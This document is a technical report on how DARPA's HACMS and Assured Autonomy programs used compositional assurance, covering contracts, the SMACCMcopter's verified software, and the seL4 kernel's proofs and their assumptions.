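# DARPA's HACMS and Assured Autonomy programs as tests of compositional assurance

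## The two programs and what compositional assurance means

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) and Assured Autonomy were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the United States military's agency for long-range research. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017, and its teams rebuilt the software of a quadcopter, a helicopter and ground vehicles to keep remote attackers from taking control of them. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA (2017) announced on 16 August 2017, addressed vehicles that contain neural networks and other components trained on data.

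Both programs drew on compositional assurance, which means establishing a property of a whole system from separately checked properties of its parts and of the connections between them. The approach is useful because whole systems are too large to verify in full. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, judged that verifying all software to full correctness was well beyond the methods of the time, and that designers can rarely replace all the software on an existing system. If engineers can verify a limited number of parts and show that the rest cannot interfere with them, a claim about the whole vehicle becomes feasible, though its strength depends on how well they have accounted for the way the parts fit together.

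### HACMS

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who joined DARPA as a program manager in 2011, presented HACMS to prospective bidders on 21 February 2012. Its premise was that vehicles built with formal methods could be far more secure than the norm. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software, or a model of software, meets a specification. A proof can exclude a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas a security patch removes one vulnerability after somebody has found it. One such class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

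These proofs were meant to be conditional from the start. DARPA's 2012 briefing slides, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)*, call for a proof that the finished program implements its specification and satisfies its safety and security policies, provided that the hardware and environment match their descriptions. Composition was an open research problem at that point. Fisher's talk abstract, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, says that a key technical challenge was to develop proofs that engineers could compose to build high-assurance systems out of high-assurance components.

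DARPA divided the work among experts on military vehicles, developers of operating-system components, developers of control systems, integrators, and a Red Team of professional attackers. The work ran in three 18-month phases. Towards the end of each phase, the researchers handed working vehicles to the Red Team, which checked whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to break into.

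The vehicles came in pairs, each with an open experimental platform that every researcher on the program could inspect and a "transition" vehicle that was proprietary or otherwise restricted, accessible only to researchers with ties to the organisation behind it. Researchers matured their tools on the open platform, and the transition vehicle's own experts then applied them to that vehicle. For aircraft, the pair was an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with up to two pilots or none. The avionics company Rockwell Collins and its partners developed the method for both under the SMACCM project, which ran from August 2012 to April 2017. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) is the project's final report.

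The program's threat model limited what its proofs could cover. According to Fisher and colleagues, it assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA chose remote attacks because one attacker could use them to strike many vehicles at once over a wide area. The program also assumed that the hardware was correct.

### Assured Autonomy

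HACMS dealt with software whose intended behaviour engineers could write down as rules, while Assured Autonomy dealt with learning-enabled components. DARPA's web page for the program, *Assured Autonomy*, defines such a component as one whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while it operates in a dynamic and unstructured environment. The component is usually a neural network. DARPA deliberately kept the definition broad to cover classifiers, control policies from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and learned models of a vehicle's dynamics.

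Established ways of gaining confidence in a system work poorly for these components. DARPA observed that current assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. The amount of testing needed is also a problem. Program manager Sandeep Neema's briefing to introduce the program to bidders, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), cited figures from a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars that put the testing needed at 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars.

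DARPA's answer was "continual assurance". Engineers give a provisional assurance of safety and correct function at design time, and the system then goes on monitoring, updating and evaluating that assurance in operation, as the vehicle and its surroundings change. Neema split the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools for building and verifying learning-enabled systems. Much of their output was "conditional evidence", which counts only while certain conditions hold.
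- Assurance monitoring and control covered software that watches such conditions during operation, including whether the surroundings have drifted away from the training data.
- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate as evidence changes. An assurance case is a structured argument linking a claim to sub-claims and evidence. In Neema's notional example the claim was that an autonomous ship obeys the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.
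- Integration and experimentation supplied the vehicles and the challenge problems.

The briefing also set numerical goals. Neema marked them as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own metrics, so they were ambitions for the program rather than contractual standards. A dimension here is one variable in the system's state, such as speed or heading.

| Goal | State in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
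|---|---|---|---|---|
| System size that design-time tools can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing load from monitors | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, relative to 2017 | 10,000–100,000 trials | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

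Taken literally, the bottom row would leave a development team with 10 to 100 physical trials. The rest of its evidence would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitors.

DARPA planned to run Assured Autonomy from May 2018 to April 2022, in one phase of 18 months and two of 15. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported the results of Phase 1 on 29 January 2020. Research teams had worked with Boeing on an aircraft taxiing on an airfield, with the US Army on the Polaris MRZR, a military ground vehicle, and with Northrop Grumman on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Neema said then that important work remained before the technologies were eligible for real-world deployment. DARPA's page gives no closing date for the program. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), an entry on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office, still listed the program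 on 9 May 2022, with William Martin as project lead.

### Contracts and their two obligations

To reason about a system from its parts, engineers need a description of each part that leaves out its inner workings. The SMACCM team began with a model in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for a system's components, connections and timing. The model treats each component as a black box, and the team attached a contract to each one that pairs its assumptions about its inputs and surroundings with what it guarantees in return. Rockwell Collins saw a practical benefit in being able to reason with a contract before the component exists and then give the same contract to a supplier as the specification.

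Let the whole system have the assumption Aₛ and the guarantee Gₛ, and let its components, numbered 1 to n, have assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and guarantees G₁ to Gₙ. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the argument has to meet two obligations:

Aₛ ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ Aᵢ, for every component i

Aₛ ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ Gₛ

The upper line requires that the assumptions in every component's contract are met. The lower line requires that the guarantees together ensure the system does what it is supposed to do. Connections are written as equations, so where a wire joins two components, the output of one equals the input of the other. Where components feed one another in a loop, an assumption could end up depending on itself. The reasoning therefore has to run forward in time, with each component required to meet its guarantee only as long as its assumptions have held up to that moment.

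The SMACCM team automated this check in a tool called AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment), which it later used on the Little Bird. AGREE translates the model and its contracts into problems for a model checker, a program that either proves a property of a model or returns a counterexample. The check also works in layers, since a component can itself be a system with its own components and contracts.

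*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*, a 2016 Rockwell Collins presentation by Cofer, Backes and colleagues, gives a small example with three components.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | input < 10 | output < 50 |
| A | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
| B | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| C | nothing | output = input 1 + input 2 |

Suppose the system's input goes to A, A's output goes to B and C, and B's output goes to C, which produces the system's output. This wiring fits the order of the proof obligations in the presentation, where A's guarantee helps prove B's assumption. An input below 10 is also below 20, so A's assumption holds. A's output is less than twice the input, so it is also below 20 and satisfies B's assumption, and C has no assumptions to check.

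The system's guarantee depends on whether the components exchange whole numbers or real numbers. With whole numbers, the largest input is 9, so A's output is at most 17, B's is at most 31, and C's is at most 48, and the guarantee holds. With real numbers, A's output can be arbitrarily close to 20 and B's to 35, so their sum can approach 55 and the guarantee fails. For example, with an input of 9.9, A may produce 19.7 and B 34.6, which add up to 54.3. Every component still meets its contract in this case, so the fault is in the argument that joins them.

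An engineer can remove such a counterexample by narrowing the system's assumption to inputs below 8.75, or by strengthening B's guarantee so that its output is below its input plus 10. Either change brings the sum back under 50. The second repair illustrates Rockwell Collins's point that the component properties needed for a system-level proof become, in effect, requirements on those components. The result depends just as much on how the components are connected. If the system's input went directly to both A and B, the sum would stay below 45, even for real numbers, with every contract unchanged.

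Splitting a problem up in this way can save a great deal of computation. Cofer and colleagues presented one case, the controller of a drug infusion pump, with requirements such as zero flow when the reservoir is empty. When the controller was analyzed as a single model, the model checker ran for more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. The version composed from contracts took 4 minutes and 33 seconds. The same presentation also reported difficulties. Some requirements did not decompose because high-level statements contained details of low-level design. For at least one component, the stated requirements contradicted each other, so no implementation could have met them. A proof that rests on such a contract is worthless, so AGREE separately checks whether a contract is realizable.

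### Five questions for each vehicle

Meeting the two obligations settles a matter of logic about a model. For a vehicle, a good deal more has to be true, and five questions cover it:

1. Is the architecture's argument valid, so that the contracts and connections in the model really imply the system's guarantee?
2. Does each component meet its contract?
3. Does the platform, meaning the operating system and the computer under it, prevent interactions that the model does not show?
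4. Does the built system match the model?
5. Do the environment assumptions hold? These are the conditions on the physical world, the hardware, the users or the attackers that the proofs take as given.

The first four are the SMACCM project's elements of assurance. Rockwell Collins presents them together as the basis for claiming that a system is correct, but the evidence behind them can differ widely in strength. A supplier may prove that a component meets its contract, or may only test it, and the system-level proof looks the same either way. Even the architectural argument can rest on unproved assumptions. AGREE does not derive how a processor schedules its tasks, so the user has to state the scheduling constraints by hand. If a constraint is wrong, the proof applies to a system that differs from the real one.

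The platform matters because it must block any communication that the architecture model doesn't show. If the model shows no connection between a camera program and the flight controls, no data may pass between them, whatever the camera program does. The SMACCM design enforces this using seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness and isolation.

The team generated the software from the AADL model with a set of tools called Trusted Build. The final report states as a belief, without a proof, that the generated software has only the communication paths in the model and the same scheduling and data structures. It describes the transformations as simple enough for a person to see that the result conforms to the model. That judgement about the tool may well be right, but it carries less weight than a machine-checked theorem.

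A sound proof can most easily mislead through its assumptions about the environment. Fisher and colleagues give an example from outside the vehicles, the compiler CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end and its hardware model, and the proof depended on both being correct. About six years of processor time spent testing the verified middle of the compiler turned up no errors of the kind Regehr found in every other compiler.

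This problem grows when a vehicle has a learning-enabled component, because the most important assumption is often that the world still resembles the training data. Engineers can rarely state that assumption as precisely as "input < 20", and they cannot verify it once and for all before deployment. Assured Autonomy therefore uses monitors to do some of the checking while the vehicle is operating. The monitor is itself a component that needs a contract, including a guarantee about how quickly it detects a violation.

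## The HACMS quadcopter: software rebuilt from verified parts

The open aircraft in HACMS began as a hobbyist's drone. Its autopilot, ArduCopter, was part of ArduPilot, an open-source project with about 25 volunteer developers and thousands of users. *Building a High-Assurance Unpiloted Air Vehicle* (Pike, Hickey and colleagues, 2013) described ArduPilot as monolithic, with no communication security, no fault tolerance and no systematic approach to testing. But people were starting to use it where security mattered.

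The SMACCM team spent 16 months turning this drone into the SMACCMcopter. The software company Galois wrote new programming languages and a new autopilot, the Australian research group Data61 (then called NICTA) worked on operating systems, and Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota on the architecture. According to Fisher and colleagues, the result was about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The vehicle could stabilise itself, hold its altitude and heading, and perform about 80% of the original's satellite-guided waypoint navigation.

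### The attacker and the authorised user

The HACMS threat model assumes a fully informed remote attacker and correct hardware. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues added two assumptions to turn this model into requirements for the aircraft.

An authorised user may command anything, including a manoeuvre that destroys the vehicle. The team thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what the legitimate operator of a military drone may do with it. The software therefore has to check whether a message is well formed and comes from an authorised sender, but not whether the command is wise. An attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity gains the same freedom, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defence against that. The proofs therefore assume that the ground station and its cryptographic keys are secure.

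The other assumption is that an attacker always has access to the radio spectrum, and so can jam the link or flood the receiver with well-formed messages that later fail authorisation. The team therefore could not guarantee that a command would arrive, but it could require the vehicle to reject unauthorised commands, carry out authorised ones promptly when no such attack is under way, and switch to a planned behaviour if the link fails.

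To tell authorised messages from forged ones, the team used AES-GCM, a standard method that both encrypts and authenticates each message and adds 16 bytes to it. The Red Team had recommended existing solutions over a new protocol. Rockwell Collins acknowledged that such solutions often lack formal proofs, though some have a record of resisting real attacks. The strength of the encryption is therefore another assumption, though AES-GCM has had long public scrutiny.

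### From one program to separate tasks

The original 8-bit processor had 8 kilobytes of working memory, too little for the new design. Within six months the team had moved to a 32-bit processor with 192 kilobytes and to FreeRTOS, an open-source real-time operating system, which schedules tasks so that urgent ones run on time. It also added a layer between the autopilot and the hardware so that the rest of the code did not depend on a particular circuit board. The team could then replace the old software piece by piece.

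Rockwell Collins judged it unreasonable to expect Galois to rewrite all of ArduCopter in 18 months, so some old C code stayed in the vehicle at first. This code did not follow the communication patterns that the AADL model could express, and the model left out part of its communication. In Phase 2, Galois replaced the old code with a complete new flight controller.

In that phase the team also added a second computer, so that the quadcopter resembled the Little Bird. In the final vehicle, a command arrives by radio at the mission computer, where a component called Decrypt checks it. A server component passes it on, and it crosses an internal data bus to the flight computer, which stabilises the aircraft and drives the motors. The mission computer also runs the camera software on Linux inside a virtual machine. The team deliberately left this software unverified. The virtual machine may send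 the rest of the system only bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark objects of a chosen colour in the video.

### Ivory: memory safety through types

Programmers usually write software for small onboard computers in C because it gives them direct control over memory and timing. But C also lets a faulty program overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Galois designed Ivory to prevent these errors while preserving that control. Ivory is a restricted language embedded in Haskell, a general-purpose language with a strict type system. An Ivory program is a Haskell program that generates C code when it runs. Before it runs, Haskell's type checker rejects code that would misuse memory.

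| Error in C | How Ivory prevents it | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Following a null pointer | Every reference points to a real object | Null pointers |
| Reading or writing past the end of an array | The type of an index depends on the length of the array | Pointer arithmetic and arrays of variable length |
| Using local memory after a function has released it | The type of a reference records where its memory lives, and a function cannot return a reference to its own local memory | Requesting memory from a shared pool at run time |
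| Treating data of one type as another | A conversion must lead to a type that can hold every value, or supply a default | Untyped pointers, unions and unrestricted conversions |

Ivory uses modular arithmetic to keep array indexes in range, so an index into a 10-element array can only have the values 0 to 9. Boeing's engineers found a drawback when they used the language on the Little Bird. An index calculation that should have failed at 10 wraps round to 0 instead. The program then uses the wrong element without corrupting memory, and the mistake can be hard to find.

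Ivory also does all arithmetic at the size of the operands, whereas C normally widens 8-bit numbers first. Suppose a is 10 and b is 250, both unsigned 8-bit numbers. In C, a − b is normally −240, so the test a − b > 0 fails unless the programmer first converts the result back to 8 bits, which makes it −240 + 256 = 16. In Ivory, the result is 16 on every processor. Galois distilled this example from a bug it had found in ArduPilot.

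The type system cannot practically rule out arithmetic overflow or division by zero, so the Ivory compiler inserts checks into the C code, and the programmer decides what happens when one fails. In 2017 the autopilot still contained about 2,500 checks that the compiler could not resolve in advance. The team had tried to resolve them with a model checker, but the whole program was too large for it. Many of the checks also depended on conditions that the user had to supply, such as the range of a sensor's readings, and some involved arithmetic that the model checker could not decide. Rockwell Collins hoped to prove later that none of the checks could fail.

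The claim of memory safety depends on how far Ivory itself had been verified. In *Guilt Free Ivory*, Elliott, Pike and colleagues modelled the language in the theorem prover Isabelle and proved that programs that pass the type checker keep their types as they run and never get stuck in an undefined state. While working on the proof, they also found minor bugs in the real implementation. However, the theorem applies only to the model. A proof that the C code the compiler generates behaves as the Ivory program prescribes was still unfinished in 2017, and Rockwell Collins rated the assurance below that of a fully verified compiler such as CompCert. The compiler was small enough for a person to inspect, though, at about 1,200 lines in 2013.

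### Tower and eChronos

Ivory made individual functions safe, but Galois was still writing the code between them by hand in C. This "glue code" starts tasks, passes messages and locks shared data, and mistakes in it can undo the safety of the functions it connects. Tower, an extension of Ivory, generates the glue code, so the programmer never has to use the operating system's locks and signals directly. Instead, the programmer declares a fixed set of tasks, the channels between them, and the type of message each channel carries. In one small example, a task sends an on-or-off value over a channel every 100 milliseconds, and another task receives the value and switches a light.

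Tower also generates an AADL model of the same tasks and channels, so the model that engineers analyse and the flight code come from one source. Building Tower took about four engineer-months. In *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, Hickey, Pike and colleagues reported an autopilot of about 50,000 lines of C, generated from 10,000 lines of Ivory and Tower in less than two engineer-years.

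The final vehicle's flight computer runs these tasks on eChronos, a real-time operating system from Data61. Its designers proved that the running task always has the highest priority of those ready to run. The proof covers a detailed model of the system, including interrupts, which can occur at almost any moment. Data61 separately used model checking to show that the C code of eChronos has no undefined behaviour.

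The flight computer's processor has no memory management unit, the hardware that stops one task from altering another's memory. eChronos therefore cannot isolate tasks, and its scheduling proof assumes that they do not alter each other's memory. Ivory is meant to guarantee this, so the two are linked by a contract like those between components in the architecture. Any handwritten C on the same chip needs its own evidence, because a single stray write could invalidate the assumption for every task. The mission computer is less exposed to this problem because it runs the seL4 kernel, which isolates components.

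### Trusted Build

Trusted Build uses the threads, priorities, timing and connections in the AADL model to generate the operating system's configuration and the glue code that carries messages. A single command then compiles everything into a system image, the file that engineers load onto the computer.

Cofer and colleagues state that they formally verified only one part of this tool, the code for communication between components on seL4. If component A sends a message to component B by calling it directly, a malicious B can leave A stuck by never returning. To prevent this, Trusted Build can place a small monitor between them. A puts its message into the monitor's queue, the monitor notifies B without waiting for a reply, and B collects the message.

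For each such monitor, the tool generates a machine-checked proof of how its queue behaves, which is useful but covers only a narrow part of the build. The proof shows that adding to a queue with room makes it longer and removing from a nonempty queue makes it shorter. If the queue is full or empty, the corresponding operation reports failure and changes no memory beyond its own.

For the rest, the team relied on the simplicity of the transformations and on outside scrutiny. The Red Team had the generator's source code and had found no security violation in its output by the 2017 final report. A more awkward gap was that the build included many C files that did not appear in the AADL model. The team had planned to derive the whole build from the model, but the build process it had inherited from the FreeRTOS version was too tangled. Rockwell Collins left a principled solution to future work.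 Until there is one, the belief that the software contains only the communication paths in the model depends on people knowing what those files do.

### The three properties from Phase 1

Fisher and colleagues list three properties of the whole vehicle that the team had proved by the end of Phase 1:

1. The SMACCMcopter is memory safe, so attacks that depend on corrupting its memory do not work.
2. It drops every message that is unauthenticated or malformed.
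3. If an authenticated, well-formed message reaches the vehicle, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The third property rules out an aircraft that satisfies the second by ignoring everyone. It is a liveness property, meaning that something desirable must eventually happen, but it applies only if the message reaches the vehicle. When a jammer drowns out the signal before the receiver can recover a message, the property does not require the software to do anything. No program on the aircraft could remove this limitation, so the team added a module that detects when an attacker is flooding the channel and responds in a way that suits the mission.

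"Eventually" also sets no deadline. For a flying vehicle, a late command can be as bad as a lost one, but the evidence on timing was weaker. Rockwell Collins could not do a schedulability analysis of the flight software, which would have shown whether every task meets its deadline. AADL could not describe precisely enough which incoming events trigger which outgoing ones, and the team found no analysis tool it trusted for a system with so many irregular events.

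When the team split the software across two computers in Phase 2, commands had to cross the internal bus, which carries at most 8 bytes of data per packet. Data61 and Galois designed a protocol that cuts longer messages into fragments and reassembles them. Data61 proved, for a model of the protocol, that every message sent is received if the bus itself loses nothing, a condition similar to the one on the radio link.

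None of the three properties requires the quadcopter to fly well. In October 2013, Pike and colleagues still listed both the architectural properties and the flight controllers as unverified. The Phase 1 results dealt with the architecture, but a vehicle with badly tuned control laws could still satisfy all three properties.

### Tracing commands with Resolute

Rejecting forged messages at Decrypt protects the vehicle only if commands cannot reach the motors by another route. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a tool, Resolute, to check this. Resolute mainly analyzes a system's structure, whereas AGREE analyzes its behavior over time. An engineer writes a claim and the rules that would justify it, and Resolute applies those rules to the AADL model to generate an assurance case.

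Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, applied it to the claim that the motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. The argument divides into two parts: only the ground station can send messages that pass Decrypt, and the motor controller receives only messages that have passed Decrypt. The first part depends on the encryption and the secrecy of the keys. The second depends on the architecture, and two rules trace it through the model. With ⇐ for "holds if", they amount to this:

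OnlyDecrypted(component x) ⇐ every connection into x carries sensor data or satisfies DecryptedLink

DecryptedLink(connection c) ⇐ nothing can alter the data on c, and the source of c is either Decrypt or a component that satisfies OnlyDecrypted

The rules refer to each other, so Resolute works backwards from the motors. The motor controller takes its commands from a stability and navigation component. Resolute confirms that nothing can alter the data on that connection, then applies the same rule to that component, which receives its messages from further upstream. The search continues until every branch ends at Decrypt or at a sensor. If the analysis succeeds, each claim gets a check mark.

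For the failed case, Gacek and colleagues changed only the model, adding a safety controller that could send messages to the vehicle without going through Decrypt. The tool traced the new connection to a source that was neither Decrypt nor protected by it, and marked the claim as failed. Such a bypass is realistic, since the real SMACCMcopter accepted commands from a separate hobby radio that communicated directly with the flight computer for safety during demonstration flights. A claim about the ground station would have to treat such a radio as a second authorised source or exclude it explicitly.

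The simple rules worked on a simplified model. The real model had seven times as many software components, and its data flowed in cycles, so a backward search could return to its starting point without settling the claim. The team switched to a forward search. New rules computed the set of all components that data could reach before passing through Decrypt, then justified the claims that this set was complete and that no component in it had access to the motor controller. Few of the other rules needed to change.

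Resolute takes its rules as given, so a completed case is only as sound as those rules. Under one rule, a program's memory counts as protected if the model names seL4 as its operating system, and the tool does not examine the kernel itself. Under another, the memory counts as protected if every program sharing it is memory safe. The rules are sufficient but not complete, so the vehicle may still be secure when the tool finds no argument for a claim. The tracing rule covers the route of commands and has to allow sensor data into a component without decryption, so it would not by itself stop a forged satellite signal from misleading the navigation.

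*ACCESS* (2024), a paper on assurance cases for safety-critical systems, criticises Resolute for working only at the level of the architecture, since applying it to an implementation would create too many states to search. It adds that the language may be unable to express safety arguments properly, because these draw on hazard models as well as connections. The first limit matters less in HACMS, where other tools handled the implementation. The second is more serious for anyone who wants to reuse the method, because a map of connections is enough to determine whether a message can bypass Decrypt but not to settle many safety questions.

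### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The evidence for the SMACCMcopter varied in strength across the five questions that apply to each vehicle.

| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Under Resolute's rules, commands reach the motors only through Decrypt | The rules | Only the ground station can produce messages that pass Decrypt |
| Components | Type safety for a model of Ivory | Ivory's compiler, handwritten drivers, flight control | The 2,500 remaining run-time checks never fail |
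| Platform | eChronos scheduling, on a model; the seL4 kernel | Performance in flight | Tasks on the flight computer respect each other's memory |
| Build | Message queues between some seL4 components | The rest of Trusted Build | Code from different generators fits together |
| Environment | Nothing | Behaviour under attack | Correct hardware, secret keys, a trusted ground station |

The serious faults the team encountered during integration were in unverified parts. Device drivers took the most time. In Phase 2, a communication driver failed to clear its interrupt, so under heavy load the processor kept handling the same interrupt until the vehicle failed. The team found the cause two weeks before the demonstration, after at least a person-month of work.

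Other faults came from mismatches between code generated by two tools, Ivory and Trusted Build. Each tool produced its own C header files, which declare the arguments a function takes. For one function, Ivory's header specified a pointer to the current time, while Trusted Build's specified the time itself. The C tools did not compare the two headers, and the quadcopter deadlocked sporadically. A similar mismatch on the Little Bird caused a buffer overflow. Ivory's code treated a buffer as 300 bytes long, but Trusted Build had declared it as 67 bytes, so an Ivory routine that cleared the buffer overwrote the memory beyond it and crashed the program. Ivory's type system rules out this kind of error, but its type checker had never processed Trusted Build's header.

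## The seL4 kernel: what its proofs cover and what they assume

The Little Bird's buffer overflow was an interaction that no architecture model contained. AGREE and Resolute analyze the connections that engineers declare, so their conclusions hold only if something in the running system blocks all other connections. On the quadcopter's flight computer, this blocking depends on Ivory's type checker. The mission computers of both aircraft run seL4, which blocks undeclared connections whatever language the programmer used. A program can still overrun its own buffer, but the kernel confines the damage to memory that the program already had permission to write.

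### Capabilities and partitions

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, so a bug in it can break any separation between programs. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only basic mechanisms for memory, threads, messages, interrupts and processor time, and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Gernot Heiser, who worked on the kernel for the SMACCM project, put seL4's size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines in *seL4* (2026).

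A program on seL4 can use a page of memory, a communication channel or any other object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the operations its holder may perform. The kernel keeps these tokens in its own memory, so programs cannot forge them. A holder can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights and revoke it later.

Suppose the Linux virtual machine that runs the quadcopter's camera software holds capabilities only for its own memory and for the channel that carries bounding boxes. An attacker who controls the camera software can send false boxes but cannot write to the bus that leads to the flight computer, because the kernel refuses requests made without a capability for the bus. The capabilities that programs hold, and those they can pass on, therefore determine every interaction the kernel will allow. Engineers can compare these capabilities with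 the architecture model.

Capabilities also protect the supply of memory. At start-up, the kernel hands all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the partitions. To create a thread, a program must provide memory from its own share for the kernel's record of that thread. One partition therefore cannot exhaust the kernel's memory and leave none for the others.

### CAmkES: from components to capabilities

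Working out these capabilities by hand would be slow and error-prone. The SMACCM team used CAmkES (Component Architecture for Microkernel-based Embedded Systems), a component framework for seL4. Trusted Build translates the AADL model into a CAmkES description of components and connections. A connection can be a function call between components, a signal without data, or shared memory. CAmkES generates the code for these connections, and a separate program distributes the capabilities at start-up. Rockwell Collins noted that research outside the project had produced a verified version of that program.

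Data61 extended CAmkES to generate proofs about its own output. The main property proved is that calling a function in another component has the same effect as calling it locally. An engineer can therefore reason about the components as if they were one program, and the conclusions still hold when the calls become messages between partitions.

These proofs assume that the components' own code follows the C standard and leaves the generated code's memory alone. They also assume valid CAmkES code at both ends of a connection, so they do not apply when one end is malicious. In HACMS, the connection most likely to have an attacker at one end was the one to a Linux virtual machine, and Rockwell Collins named communication with such a machine as a case that needs extra checks on each message.

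### The chain of proofs

The central proof about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification prescribes. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, and a more detailed executable specification describes how. If each name below stands for the set of behaviours possible at that level, and ⊆ means "is contained in", the full chain is:

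binary code ⊆ C code ⊆ executable specification ⊆ abstract specification

If seL4's abstract specification never lets a program write to memory without authority, then neither does its binary code. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks the proof from the specification down to the C code. Separate automatic tools compare the C code with the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Some of these tools offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL.

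A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits something dangerous. The seL4 researchers therefore proved security properties of the specification. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority, and availability means that it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn another's information without authority. If two runs differ only in data that a partition may not see, that partition must observe the same thing in both.

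According to Heiser, the first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, more than 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Heiser also reported that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules would ideally reduce the effort from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so ten modules would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser called this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would together be longer than the original. Splitting does not help with seL4 itself, because its functions depend too heavily on one another to separate. Compositional assurance on these vehicles therefore rests on a component that researchers had to verify as a whole, an effort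 that makes sense only because many systems can reuse the kernel.

Such proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 developers list the proofs' assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. If any of them is false, one partition may be able to affect another even though every proof is correct.

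| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | A fault changes another partition's memory, or the processor fails to enforce a permission |
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct | The kernel fails to save a register when it switches programs, and one program's value ends up in another |
| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | A partition keeps access to memory that the kernel has given to somebody else |
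| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct initial state | A partition starts with access it should not have |
| The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to be safe | The kernel reads or writes the wrong memory on a partition's behalf |
| Devices do not misuse direct access to memory | A partition's driver instructs a device to overwrite another partition or the kernel |
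| The model includes every channel through which information can flow (confidentiality only) | A partition infers another's secrets from how long operations take |

In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that violated the hardware assumption on many processors by letting programs infer the contents of memory they had no permission to read. Version 9.0.0 of seL4 added mitigations for x86 processors (seL4, 2018).

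Direct memory access lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor's memory protection. This is a particular concern for vehicles, which have many devices. According to Rockwell Collins, a malicious driver could use such a device to overwrite the kernel, and an outside attacker could do the same by compromising a complex device such as a fast network card. Some boards have a System MMU, which restricts each device to its own region of memory. The SMACCM team specified its behaviour formally but left it out of the verification. seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the list of kernel builds that have proofs, still includes none that covers this kind of protection.

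Without an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can access, seL4's proofs apply only if the drivers for devices that use direct memory access (DMA) are also verified. Data61 used a tool called Termite to generate some of the quadcopter's drivers from formal descriptions of the hardware. Termite could handle serial ports and other simple connections but could not generate the code that manages DMA queues, so programmers had to write that part by hand.

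Timing channels can exist even when all memory permissions are correct. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs that share a cache, the small fast memory next to the processor. When one program uses a certain part of memory, it can push the other's data out of the cache. The other program's next access is then slow, and the delay reveals which part of memory the first program used. Such leaks matter even though HACMS aimed mainly to prevent attackers from taking control, because the argument about commands depends on secret keys. An attacker who extracted a key through a timing channel could send commands that pass Decrypt.

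The confidentiality theorem also came with restrictions that would be hard to meet in a working vehicle. It required direct memory access to be off and device interrupts, the signals hardware uses to interrupt the processor, not to be delivered (NICTA, 2013). Until mid-2026, developers also had to set the processor time for each security domain before compiling the kernel and could not change it while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, then delivered a verified way to switch between schedules while the system runs.

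### Which versions had proofs

A proof for one processor does not automatically apply to another, because the kernel's code for memory protection and interrupts differs between them. Supporting virtual machines requires more code. The table compares the proofs available at the end of HACMS and in late 2026.

| Kernel version | End of HACMS, 2017 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, no virtual machines | Functional and binary correctness, integrity, confidentiality | The same |
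| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Functional correctness | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | None | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | None | Functional and binary correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
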